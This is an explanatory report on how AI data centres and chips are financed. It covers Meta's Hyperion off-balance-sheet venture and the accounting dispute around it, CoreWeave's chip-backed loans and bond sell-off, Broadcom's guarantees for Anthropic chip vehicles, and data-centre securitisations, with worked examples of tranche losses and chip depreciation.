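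Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated! Ernst & Young issues warning* describes Beignet as a holding company on Blue Owl's side, which fits Meta's announcement that the debt funds part of Blue Owl's contribution. Some accounts instead treat Beignet as the joint venture itself. The notes exceed Blue Owl's share of the development costs, about $21.6 billion. Much of the difference probably covers interest during construction, because Meta's leases do not begin until 2029.

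The notes mature in May 2049 and pay 6.581 percent, or 2.25 percentage points over Treasuries, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation. The vehicle repays them gradually out of the rent, so it will not have to refinance a large sum at maturity. Amazon paid a spread of 1.3 points on its 50-year bond in March 2026. The comparison is rough because the two sales were months apart, but an extra point on $27.3 billion costs about $270 million a year, which Meta ultimately pays through its rent.

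The asset manager PIMCO held about $18 billion of the notes when they went on sale, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Within days the notes were trading above 110 cents on the dollar, which gave PIMCO a paper profit of roughly $2 billion (The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025)). Investors would evidently have accepted a lower interest rate.

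Lenders to Meta and Blue Owl's data centre project relied largely on Meta's credit. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) describes a campus of just over 2 gigawatts. The A+ rating is one notch below Meta's own. The Information reported that the agency's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky and relied on Meta's backing. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war for the deal.

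Meta's report for the quarter ending 31 March 2026 gives the terms of the leases and the guarantee. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it up to a total of 20 years. Rent for the first four years totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. At that rent and a 6 percent discount rate, Meta would record a lease liability of about $10.7 billion for four years of rent, or $35 billion for 20 years.

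The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and other conditions apply, it must pay the difference between the property's value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total, slightly more than the development budget, and decline over time.

If the vehicle repaid the notes in equal annual instalments from 2029, it would still owe about $24 billion when the first leases end in 2033. According to Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, as cited in the MTS compilation, the guarantee always exceeds the remaining debt. If he is right, noteholders can lose money after Meta leaves only if Meta cannot pay or the guarantee's conditions are not met. Meta's report does not list those conditions.

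### The dispute over Hyperion's accounting

Meta does not consolidate the venture, so in March 2026 its balance sheet showed only the value of its stake, $2.37 billion. A footnote put Meta's maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion, the sum of the stake, the first four years of rent, its remaining construction payments and the full guarantee. Meta is unlikely to lose that much, because the guarantee will have shrunk by the time Meta has paid four years of rent. The accounting attracted attention because the two figures are so far apart. Meta's own long-term debt was $58.75 billion, and including all of Hyperion's notes would have raised it by nearly half.

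Meta's guarantee exposes it to significant losses, so it must include the venture on its balance sheet if it also controls the venture's most important decisions. Meta argues that these are the decisions about selling the buildings or finding new tenants, and that it does not control them. This argument is reasonable because the leases fix most of the venture's income while Meta stays, so the largest uncertainty is what the campus would be worth without Meta.

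But Meta manages the construction and the property, and it alone decides whether the owners will need another tenant. According to deepquarry and McKenna, Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025 called some of the assumptions behind Meta's accounting implausible, given how closely the buildings follow Meta's needs.

Meta's later plans strengthen the critics' case. In July 2026 it announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts at a cost of more than $50 billion, and it will own the expansion alone, according to Quartz (2026). Meta now has more reason to keep the original buildings, and a new tenant would have to operate beside a much larger Meta site. It is therefore harder to argue that finding new tenants is the decision that matters most.

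EY, which audits Meta, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a material item that requires especially difficult judgement. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) treats the listing as a sign that the decision was borderline. deepquarry and McKenna reply that auditors use the label for complex subjects and that it is not evidence of aggressive accounting. They are right about the label, so it gives little support to either side.

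Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American companies' financial reporting, said in December 2025 that such ventures require careful evaluation. Longport reports that the SEC had already sent Meta a letter accepting its accounting treatment. The SEC does not publish such consultations, but Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* (2026) reports a records request for the correspondence. In April 2026 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, opened a research project on data-centre financing (XBRL International's *FASB launches research project on data infrastructure and non-traditional lending* (2026)). The board may propose changes to the rules, according to CFO Dive.

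Rating agencies can adjust a company's reported debt, and they disagree about this case. In IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), David Gonzales of Moody's says the accounting "is not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's may therefore include an estimate of the likely payments in Meta's debt. S&P accepts that Hyperion's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to count the venture's debt as Meta's, but thinks Meta has enough freedom to leave. S&P adds nothing for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold.

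S&P's margin is less reassuring than it looks, because Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing power than it expected, and other companies might well need less at the same time. Few of them would then bid for a 2-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana. The same fall in demand would therefore make a payment both more likely and larger, so an appraisal made during a boom is weak evidence of the site's value in 2033.

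This exposes lenders to wrong-way risk, meaning that their protection is weakest when they need it. The risk is modest with Meta, which earned $55 billion from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, but it would be greater with a guarantor whose main business was AI.

Meta used the Hyperion structure again in July 2026, with BlackRock, for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, although IFR had doubted that it could serve as a template because another auditor might judge a similar deal differently. Meta's announcement describes the same 80/20 ownership, four-year leases with four extensions, and a guarantee that starts at $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt behind the $14 billion project.

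The El Paso notes mature in 2048, and BlackRock began marketing them at about 2.875 percentage points over Treasuries (Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026)). S&P gave them a preliminary A+, the same as Hyperion, and Fitch expected to assign a higher AA- (The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*). Meta can evidently repeat the structure, but investors still received about 0.4 percentage points more than Hyperion's notes were yielding at the time (Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026)).

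### Is this "shadow borrowing"?

In the BIS note, Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" (Bloomberg Law's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026)). The cloud company gets a data centre now and commits to years of payments, which the vehicle uses to service its debt. Most of that debt never appears on the company's balance sheet. Beyond how the debt is presented, the economists are concerned that private-credit funds and insurers become more dependent on the hyperscalers. A shock could spread if the vehicles had trouble refinancing, if private lenders withdrew, or if cloud companies had to pay out on their guarantees. Refinancing poses little danger at Hyperion because the rent gradually repays the notes, so the guarantee is more likely to cause trouble.

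Meta discloses its leases, guarantee and maximum exposure in its accounts, although The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) compares Hyperion with the off-balance-sheet debts of 2008. The disclosure is incomplete, however. Meta's total for leases that have not yet started includes $12.3 billion for Hyperion, while 20 years at the same rent would cost about $62 billion. Meta also does not say how quickly the guarantee declines or how much it expects to pay. Moody's wants companies to report changes in the expected payment even when a payment is not probable, which would be a useful and inexpensive reform.

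Meta also says that the short leases give it flexibility. They are more flexible than a 20-year lease, because if Meta no longer needed Hyperion in 2033 but other companies did, it could leave without paying anything more. The advantage over owning the campus is much smaller. An owner can also leave by selling, and loses money if the price has fallen. Meta has agreed to cover much the same loss, up to the threshold.

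The guarantee also limits how much risk Meta has passed to Blue Owl's funds. If Meta left in the early years and the campus then lost much of its value, Meta would lose far more than the funds would. The funds carry more of the risk as the guarantee declines, especially after it ends in the sixteenth year, and they receive most of the gain if the campus becomes more valuable.

"Shadow borrowing" is therefore a fair name for Hyperion. It would be less fair for a short lease without a guarantee, because the owners and their lenders would bear the loss if the tenant left. It also suits Oracle's Michigan leases less well, because Oracle must record the rent for their full initial term when the leases begin, so most of that obligation stays off its balance sheet only during construction.

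## Private loans and loans secured on chips

Investors in Hyperion's notes could rely on Meta's profits. Many other data centres serve younger companies that still lose money, so their lenders care more about the collateral and how soon they will be repaid. Collateral and repayment times vary widely, even among loans called private credit.

### What repays each kind of loan

A construction loan pays for a building and its power supply. The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle, which draws the money in stages as the work proceeds. The tenant pays no rent until the building is ready, so the vehicle typically borrows money to pay the interest too. If the vehicle defaults, the lender can take the land, the building and the right to collect the rent. Banks lent $18 billion in this way for an Oracle site in New Mexico, according to Quinn Emanuel.

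Construction loans usually fall due within a few years of completion, when most of the lease has yet to run. The rent covers the interest, but the vehicle generally needs a new, longer loan to repay the principal. The lender could lose money if the builders never finish or if nobody wants to refinance the completed building.

Repayment of a private-credit loan to a company depends on everything the company earns. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average private-credit loan to an AI company lasts 4.7 years. Most of the principal typically falls due at the end. The lender can seize the property listed in the loan agreement, but a specialist compute provider may already have pledged its best chips and contracts to another lender. Private-credit funds also make construction loans and chip loans, so the term "private credit" describes the lender and gives little information about the collateral.

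A chip-backed loan usually goes to a subsidiary that owns a batch of chips and has a contract to rent out their computing power. The customer's payments repay the loan month by month over about five years, which leaves little to refinance. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take over the subsidiary, with its chips and its claims against the customer. But the racks of chips often stand in a building that belongs to someone else, so the lenders must either pay for space and power to keep renting out the chips, or unplug the racks and find a buyer for used chips. A construction lender at least gets a site with a power connection, which other companies may want.

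### CoreWeave's chip loans

CoreWeave's filings show how chip-backed loans work in practice. The company uses delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), from which a borrower takes money in stages up to a deadline. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave (2026) owed about $11.8 billion on five of them:

| Loan | Owed on 31 March 2026 | Effective interest rate | Final payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | $1.4 billion | 15% | March 2028 |
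| DDTL 2.0 | $4.4 billion | 11% | August 2030 |
| DDTL 2.1 | $3.0 billion | 9% | March 2031 |
| DDTL 3.0 | $1.7 billion | 9% | August 2030 |
| DDTL 4.0 | $1.3 billion | 7% | March 2032 |

CoreWeave had only begun to draw on DDTL 4.0, which it signed in March and which lets a subsidiary borrow up to $8.5 billion until 30 June 2027. About $4.5 billion has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending in dollars, and the other $4 billion or so has a fixed rate of 2 percentage points above Treasury yields. The subsidiary repays principal every month. If a data centre is late, repayments on its share of the loan still start on a set date.

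The agreement also contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave. They limit the subsidiary's freedom to borrow more, sell assets or pay dividends to CoreWeave. The subsidiary must hold enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal and operating costs, and must protect itself against rises in interest rates and power prices. The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, but with limited exceptions they cannot pursue CoreWeave for repayment.

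That leaves the lenders with the customer's contract and the chips, and the contract matters more. The amount the subsidiary can borrow depends partly on the cost of the equipment and partly on how comfortably its forecast income covers the loan payments. DDTL 4.0 has an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), while CoreWeave's own rating is in the B range, well into junk. The same company runs the same sort of chips, so the loan's better rating must come mostly from the customer's promise to pay and the rapid repayment.

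Interest rates also suggest that lenders consider the customer's credit. CoreWeave raised DDTL 3.0 to serve OpenAI, which has no public credit rating, and pays four percentage points over SOFR on the loan. That is 1.75 points more than the floating rate on DDTL 4.0. CoreWeave closed DDTL 3.0 first, in 2025, so some of the gap may reflect lenders' growing familiarity with the company. The terms of the customer's contract matter too, and Hepp notes in his Chicago Booth article that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can cancel it after 90 days.

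Lenders have since accepted shorter customer contracts as backing for chip loans. In CoreWeave's earlier chip loans, the customers' contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan from the summer of 2026, runs for about five years but is backed by contracts shorter than that, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave says this lets it serve more business customers at higher margins. But when those contracts end, CoreWeave will have to rent out ageing chips again to repay the loan, so repayment depends much more on what old chips can earn than it did in the earlier loans.

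### What is left for CoreWeave's bondholders

CoreWeave's total debt rose from $25.1 billion in March 2026 to $35.6 billion in June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026) and about $46.9 billion by the end of September (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). This debt includes chip loans, unsecured bonds and credit from equipment makers. The bondholders have a claim on CoreWeave as a whole, but where a contract and its chips belong to a subsidiary with its own loan, they receive only what is left after the subsidiary's lenders have been paid.

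In October 2026 investors became much more worried about those leftovers. Bonds CoreWeave had sold in April with a 9.75 percent coupon fell to 81 cents on the dollar, which raised their yield above 15 percent (MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026)). The annual price of a five-year credit default swap, which insures the debt against default, rose to 8.81 percent of the amount insured, from 5.47 percent at the end of June. If bondholders could expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-seven chance of default each year. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of swaps also charge for bearing the risk.

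*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) identifies no clear trigger, though bad inflation news had pushed up Treasury yields that morning. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company. The company said its backlog of signed contracts more than supports its debt.

CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, nearly three times its debt. But the company must spend heavily on chips, buildings and power before it can collect most of that money. It expects capital spending of $37–39 billion and revenue of about $13 billion in 2026. In the third quarter its interest cost was $846 million and its operating income only $207 million. Operating income understates its ability to pay interest, because it deducts depreciation, which uses no cash that quarter. Still, CoreWeave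 cannot ignore depreciation for long, because its chips may be outdated in a few years.

David Royal of the financial firm Thrivent told MarketWatch that companies cannot refinance at 15 percent. He is right, but CoreWeave does not have to refinance at that rate soon. Of the debt it had in March, $11.7 billion was due by the end of 2027, but none of that was unsecured bonds, the first of which matures in June 2030. CoreWeave's more urgent difficulty is paying for growth.

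CoreWeave's plan for that relies on its customers. Its finance chief said in November that the parent company would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Instead, CoreWeave was preparing a loan tied to customer contracts, at a yield of about 7 to 7.5 percent, and expected customers to pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Both are much cheaper than 15 percent, but they leave less for the bondholders. Each new contract-backed loan puts another contract beyond the bondholders' reach, and after a customer prepays, CoreWeave must deliver the computing power later without receiving that cash again.

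### How fast chips lose value

There is little evidence on the resale value of used chips. Quinn Emanuel says the market value of the chips securing a $7.5 billion 2024 loan to CoreWeave had fallen sharply by January 2026, just as repayments began, but gives no prices.

Rents are more encouraging. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* finds that a shortage of AI computing power let CoreWeave negotiate higher prices in mid-2026. The lenders behind DDTL 5.5 evidently expect new customers to rent the chips after the first contracts end. However, neither piece of evidence shows how much a four-year-old chip will earn once the shortage ends.

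An old chip can keep earning rent for years even if its resale price has collapsed, because a buyer would have to move it and find somewhere with power to run it. Customers will rent old chips if the shortage of chips is worse than the shortage of electricity, but if electricity is scarcer, an operator has reason to replace them early, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

Companies often depreciate chips evenly over six years, which would leave a chip on the books at 67 percent of its cost after two years. If its market value fell by 35 percent a year, the chip would be worth only 42 percent of its cost by then.

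### An example with $10 billion of chips

Suppose a subsidiary buys $10 billion of chips. It borrows 70 percent of the cost and repays the $7 billion in equal parts over five years. If the chips lose 35 percent of their value each year, then after two years:

debt = $7 billion − 2 × $1.4 billion = $4.2 billion

value of chips = $10 billion × 0.65² ≈ $4.2 billion

The owner put in $3 billion, but that money has already been lost and no longer protects the lender. The table shows the loan through to its end, and what happens if prices suddenly halve.

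| End of year | Still owed | Value of chips | Debt left uncovered if prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 3 | $2.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5 | nothing | $1.2 billion | nothing |

The price of chips could halve if many lenders tried to sell them at once. Lenders might well have to, because a fall in demand for AI would hit many customers together. It would also leave few companies wanting more chips. In such a fire sale, each lender's sales would reduce what the others could recover.

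None of this hurts the lenders while the customer keeps paying. If the customer stops after two years, the lenders can rent out the chips instead of selling them. Suppose the original contract brought in $2.5 billion a year after running costs, a new one would bring in only $1.25 billion, and the loan charges 9 percent interest. In the third year the subsidiary owes $1.4 billion of principal and nearly $0.4 billion of interest, so it falls about $0.5 billion short. But if its income held steady, the subsidiary could repay the whole loan early in the seventh year. Lenders who waited would probably recover more than those who sold the chips at half price, though income from chips that old might well keep falling.

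### The $35 billion chip vehicle for Anthropic

The vehicle that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic has a much smaller share of equity to absorb losses. The deal is the first under AI XPV Platform, Broadcom's wider programme for financing AI chips. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, owns the vehicle and contributed $800 million of equity, according to Zhang Yaqi's *以担保换订单*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. With the $34.5 billion of debt, the total is about $35.3 billion, so the owner supplied just over 2 percent of the money, compared with 30 percent in the example above.

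Apollo (2026) announced the deal on 9 June with Blackstone, another large investment firm, as its partner. Banks bought the $6 billion senior tranche, and institutional investors, including Apollo's insurer Athene, bought the $24 billion senior tranche. The $4.5 billion junior tranche sold at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. The chips are going to sites that Fluidstack operates, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026), and Anthropic's lease payments are meant to repay the senior tranches in full within five years.

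Some bidders had to decide before they could see Anthropic's accounts, because the company had not yet filed to go public. Others declined because the vehicle draws the money in stages, so investors must keep cash ready that does not yet earn the full return. Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom and helped sell the $24 billion tranche. Zhang reports that the bank also lent money to investors in the deal.

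Apollo presented the vehicle as a way to match large, long-term investors with contracted income and fast-growing demand. Its announcement did not mention that Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, had promised to protect the senior investors. Campbell and Pau of The Information reported the promise and called the deal a risky attempt to increase demand for Broadcom's chips.

Broadcom pays only if Anthropic stops paying and the chips then sell for less than the vehicle owes its senior investors. Suppose for simplicity that all the chips arrived at once, the vehicle repays the senior tranches evenly and the chips lose 35 percent of their value a year. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, the vehicle would owe the senior investors $18 billion and own chips worth $14.9 billion, so Broadcom would have to pay about $3 billion. If a fire sale halved the price of the chips, Broadcom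 would have to pay about $10.5 billion, more than half the $19.6 billion of cash it held in May.

Broadcom also had $65 billion of its own debt. S&P expected the promise to weaken Broadcom's credit only slightly, which seems fair for a single deal. But Broadcom and its partners plan to use the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. At June's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would require about $700 billion of chips.

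In a larger deal that followed on 26 October, a new vehicle will raise $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027 (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)). This time the announcement disclosed Broadcom's support, which covers an amount equal to the first-lien debt (the debt with first claim on the equipment). If that debt makes up 85 percent of the total, as the senior tranches did in June, Broadcom has promised to support another $54 billion or so. It would lose that much only if Anthropic paid nothing and the equipment were worthless.

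### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

Nvidia's $6.3 billion agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity supports rental income rather than resale prices. Hepp argues that Nvidia has in effect guaranteed the value of its own hardware and so made it acceptable as collateral. If it had to pay, Nvidia would receive computing power it could use itself, whereas Broadcom would be covering other people's losses.

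The promise equals only about 13 percent of CoreWeave's debt in September 2026 and under 5 percent of its backlog. It could keep some chips earning revenue while CoreWeave looks for a new customer, but it could not replace one of the company's largest customers for long.

### When the guarantor fails with the borrower

Both agreements expose lenders to wrong-way risk. Broadcom's promise protects them well against the failure of one AI lab, but much less well against a collapse in the whole industry. If Anthropic alone got into trouble, perhaps because its customers had moved to a rival, the rival would need more computing power and might buy or rent the chips. Broadcom's own business could still be healthy enough that it could easily afford to pay. In a general slump in AI, however, Anthropic would be more likely to default, used chips would sell for less, and Broadcom would be losing orders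 just as the vehicle asked it for money.

Broadcom's forecasts do not solve this problem. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects AI revenue of $115 billion in the 2027 financial year and $230 billion in the next, according to SiliconANGLE. If he is right, Broadcom could afford a $10.5 billion payment, but Anthropic would then probably be paying its rent anyway.

Nvidia is in a similar position, because CoreWeave is most likely to have unsold capacity when demand for Nvidia's chips is also weak. Campbell and Pau consider Broadcom's promise riskier than Nvidia's because Nvidia is wealthier.

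### Circular financing and the suppliers' defence

When suppliers and customers fund one another in this way, it is called circular financing. In June's deal, investors lend to a vehicle partly because Broadcom supports the debt, and the vehicle spends their money on Broadcom's chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, and Google guarantees the leases on some of the buildings that house the chips. It has made more than $5 billion of these guarantees through Fluidstack, Quinn Emanuel reports, and received the right to buy up to 14 percent of TeraWulf in return for its support at Lake Mariner. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose money on its shares and its lease guarantees at the same time as Broadcom had to pay the chip vehicle's investors.

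Circular financing also makes demand for chips harder to judge. Broadcom records a sale when the vehicle buys its chips, years before anyone knows whether Anthropic can pay for them all. Some of those sales might not have happened without Broadcom's promise, so its revenue growth is weaker evidence of independent demand than it looks.

But money does enter the circle from outside, because Anthropic's revenue comes from customers paying to use its models. At an average interest rate of 6 percent, repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $8.2 billion a year, roughly a sixth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. This does not prove that Anthropic can afford the lease, since it was not yet profitable and had many other bills.

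Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, defended its support in September, saying it was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the large initial investments they need to make. Tan said supporting them made economic sense for Broadcom. The terms of the June deal give this defence some force, because Broadcom earns its profit on the chips at the start, the junior investors lose money before it does, and its exposure shrinks with every lease payment.

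The argument works if the labs' revenue is only late. If the revenue never comes, Broadcom will have helped to build too many chips and agreed to cover part of the loss. The total of such promises across the industry is still hard to know. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The figure is an undiscounted maximum, and it combines guarantees, which may never cost anything, with purchases that the companies expect to make.

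## Securities backed by data-centre rents

Once a data centre is open, its owner usually has to replace the construction loan. One way is securitisation, which means selling investors securities backed by the rent. These securities generally finance sites that are already open and let (Callahan 2026, *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*), so buyers avoid the risk that the building never opens. They still depend on tenants continuing to pay and on someone being willing to refinance the debt.

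### Two kinds of security

To issue an asset-backed security (ABS), an owner puts its data centres into a special-purpose vehicle, which sells notes to investors. The noteholders have a claim on the company that operates the sites, on its leases and income, and on the property itself, according to the *Data Center E-Primer* (2026) from CREFC, a property-finance trade body.

In a commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS), a trust holds a mortgage on the property and passes the borrower's payments on to investors. In November 2026, for example, Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million CMBS to buy a new data centre that Amazon leases in northern Virginia, as Coen (2026) reported in *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*.

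In an ABS, the owner can add data centres that meet agreed standards and sell more notes against the larger pool, whereas the collateral for a CMBS is fixed. An ABS is therefore more convenient for a company that keeps opening sites, while a CMBS more often finances one building or campus. Barclays puts the average deal at about $600 million for ABS and $1.2 billion for CMBS, according to Callahan. Both are much smaller than the $27.3 billion of notes for Meta's Hyperion campus, so the largest AI projects still have to borrow elsewhere.

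### From rent to repayment

The rent first covers taxes, running costs and fees, then interest on the senior notes, then interest on the junior notes. The owner keeps what is left. Most deals also hold a cash reserve, often enough for 6 to 12 months, in case a tenant leaves.

Suppose a vehicle has sold $500 million of notes at 5.5 percent interest and collects $50 million a year after running costs. It pays $27.5 million in interest, and the owner keeps the other $22.5 million. None of the money repays principal, because data-centre ABS usually pay only interest until their anticipated repayment date (ARD), typically five or seven years after the sale. Investors expect the owner to have refinanced the notes by then, but the legal deadline for repayment is much later, often 30 or 35 years after the sale, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS*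 (2026).

An owner that misses the ARD is therefore not in default, but its $22.5 million goes to repaying the notes instead, and the interest rate typically rises. Leaving that rise aside, the vehicle would repay everything in about 15 more years if its income held steady. If new tenants paid so little that income fell by 30 percent, repayment would take about 29 years, longer than the 25 years that a 30-year note has left after a five-year ARD. If income fell by 45 percent, it would cover only the interest.

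The owner has a strong reason to refinance on time, because otherwise it loses the leftover rent. But lenders are most likely to refuse when rents have fallen or data centres have gone out of favour, so investors would probably have to rely on slow repayment when it works worst. GlobalCapital supports S&P's decision not to rate these notes above the single-A range, partly because nobody knows how attractive today's buildings will be to tenants in 20 years.

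Many deals start holding back cash from the owner before the ARD if income weakens. According to CREFC, the vehicle in deals rated by Moody's typically keeps the leftover cash once income falls below 1.35 times the debt payments, and uses it to repay principal once income falls below 1.2 times. In the example, those levels are about $37 million and $33 million a year. This protects investors well against a gradual decline across many tenants, but much less when a building has one tenant, whose rent may be paid in full one month and stop the next.

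Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) more often have a fixed maturity, when the borrower must repay the whole loan or default. KBRA describes a five-year, $1.05 billion loan on two neighbouring data centres in Allen, Texas. The borrower pays only interest during the term, so it will still owe the full $1.05 billion at the end. Some CMBS have an anticipated repayment date (ARD) instead. According to KBRA, the $1.26 billion loan behind BX 2026-VLT10 has an ARD after ten years and a final maturity after twenty.

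### Who loses first

Suppose a $1 billion pool of leases backs a senior tranche of $700 million, a middle tranche of $200 million and a junior tranche of $100 million. The junior investors take losses first, then the middle investors, then the senior ones.

| Loss on the pool | Junior investors lose | Middle investors lose | Senior investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($50 million) | $50 million, or half | nothing | nothing |
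| 15% ($150 million) | $100 million, or everything | $50 million, or a quarter | nothing |
| 35% ($350 million) | $100 million, or everything | $200 million, or everything | $50 million, or 7% |

Dividing the pool gives senior investors a much safer investment than the pool itself, though the total loss stays the same. Cautious insurers can then buy most of the debt, while funds that want a higher return buy the rest.

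The owner's equity gives all three groups some further protection, because the debt is smaller than the value of the property. In recent ABS deals, the debt has generally been no more than about 70 percent of that value, according to CREFC's figures. After 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act also required sellers of asset-backed securities to keep part of the risk, usually 5 percent, so that they would share the losses if they packaged bad loans.

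On 29 July 2026, SEC staff agreed with the law firm Latham & Watkins that data-centre securitisations fall outside this rule. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) sets out the argument. The rule covers assets that turn into cash within a finite period, such as a mortgage, which ends when the borrower repays it. A data centre outlasts the notes and may gain value. Latham contrasted this with a CMBS on a single property, whose issuer owns only a loan, so the reasoning does not exempt CMBS from the rule.

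The exemption makes little difference while owners keep 30 percent of the value at risk. But lawyers say it lets owners hold less equity, and the letter has no legal force, so the SEC could change its position. The argument is also hard to square with how Moody's rates these deals. At the legal deadline, Moody's counts only the value of the land, because it cannot tell what the building will be worth by then.

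### Ten leases, one tenant

Tranches protect senior investors only if the leases are unlikely to fail together. Take a pool of ten equal leases worth $100 million each. Over the life of the deal, each has a 5 percent chance of default, and a lease that defaults is worth nothing. The junior tranche is $200 million, so it can absorb two defaults, and the senior tranche of $800 million loses money from the third. If the tenants are independent, the chance of at least three defaults is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

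1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 1.2%

If one company has signed all ten leases, either all of them default or none do. The senior investors then have a 5 percent chance of losing their entire investment.

In an intermediate case, ten separate tenants all depend on AI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a slump, and each tenant has a 32 percent chance of default in a slump and a 2 percent chance otherwise. Each tenant's overall chance of default is still 5 percent.

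| Who has signed the ten leases | Chance that senior investors lose money | Average senior loss | Average junior loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tenants | 1.2% | $1.3 million | $48.7 million |
| Ten tenants exposed to the same slump | 6.8% | $13.5 million | $36.5 million |
| One tenant | 5% | $40 million | $10 million |

The average total loss is $50 million in every row, but the split between junior and senior investors changes. Junior investors do best with a single tenant because they usually lose nothing, while senior investors' average loss is about 30 times what it would be with independent tenants. Investors in mortgage securities made a similar mistake before 2008, and repackaging the junior tranches into new securities made it worse.

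The example overstates the risk in many real deals. A landlord can usually find another tenant for a building with a power connection, and the single tenant is often a company like Microsoft, whose chance of default is far below 5 percent. If that chance were 0.5 percent, senior investors would be less likely to lose money than with ten independent tenants at 5 percent each. But they would depend on one company's credit instead of a varied pool, and dividing the debt into more tranches would not change that. CloudHQ's $1.4 billion ABS of 2026 has five tranches and two tenants, one of them Microsoft, according to GlobalCapital's *CloudHQ's $1.4bn data center ABS* (2026). The two most junior tranches total $200 million, or about 14 percent of the deal, and losing either tenant without finding a replacement could easily cost more than that.

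Buying many deals may not diversify investors' exposure much either. GlobalCapital notes that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google, CoreWeave and Nvidia repeatedly appear as tenants, which gives investors "very similar exposure in a different wrapper". Some investors have noticed the overlap. QTS, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone, sold a $750 million ABS in January 2026 and a $1.95 billion CMBS in February, then met resistance when it returned to the market in March. According to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* (2026), investors said that famous tenants were not a good enough reason to keep buying QTS's debt.

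### A deal with 1,757 customers

DataBank rents out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own computers. In January 2026 it offered $665 million of notes backed by 36 data centres. KBRA counted 1,757 customers. The largest provided only 3.9 percent of recurring revenue, and the top 20 together provided about 34 percent.

The notes come in two main classes, A-2 and B, with an anticipated repayment date in February 2031. CREFC puts the loan-to-value ratio at 48 to 50 percent, so the sites could lose about half of their estimated value before noteholders lost money. However, DataBank leases 14 of the 36 sites rather than owning them, so investors could not sell the land there to recover their money. Those 14 sites produce more than a quarter of the income.

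No single customer's default would do much damage to this pool. Its weakness is that customers can leave when their contracts expire. The contracts had an average of two years left, so most will probably expire at least once before the ARD, and DataBank will have to keep persuading customers to stay. KBRA allows for this sort of risk by assuming several rounds of tenant defaults, a delay before new tenants arrive and lower rents from them, then checking whether the vehicle could still repay the notes by the legal deadline.

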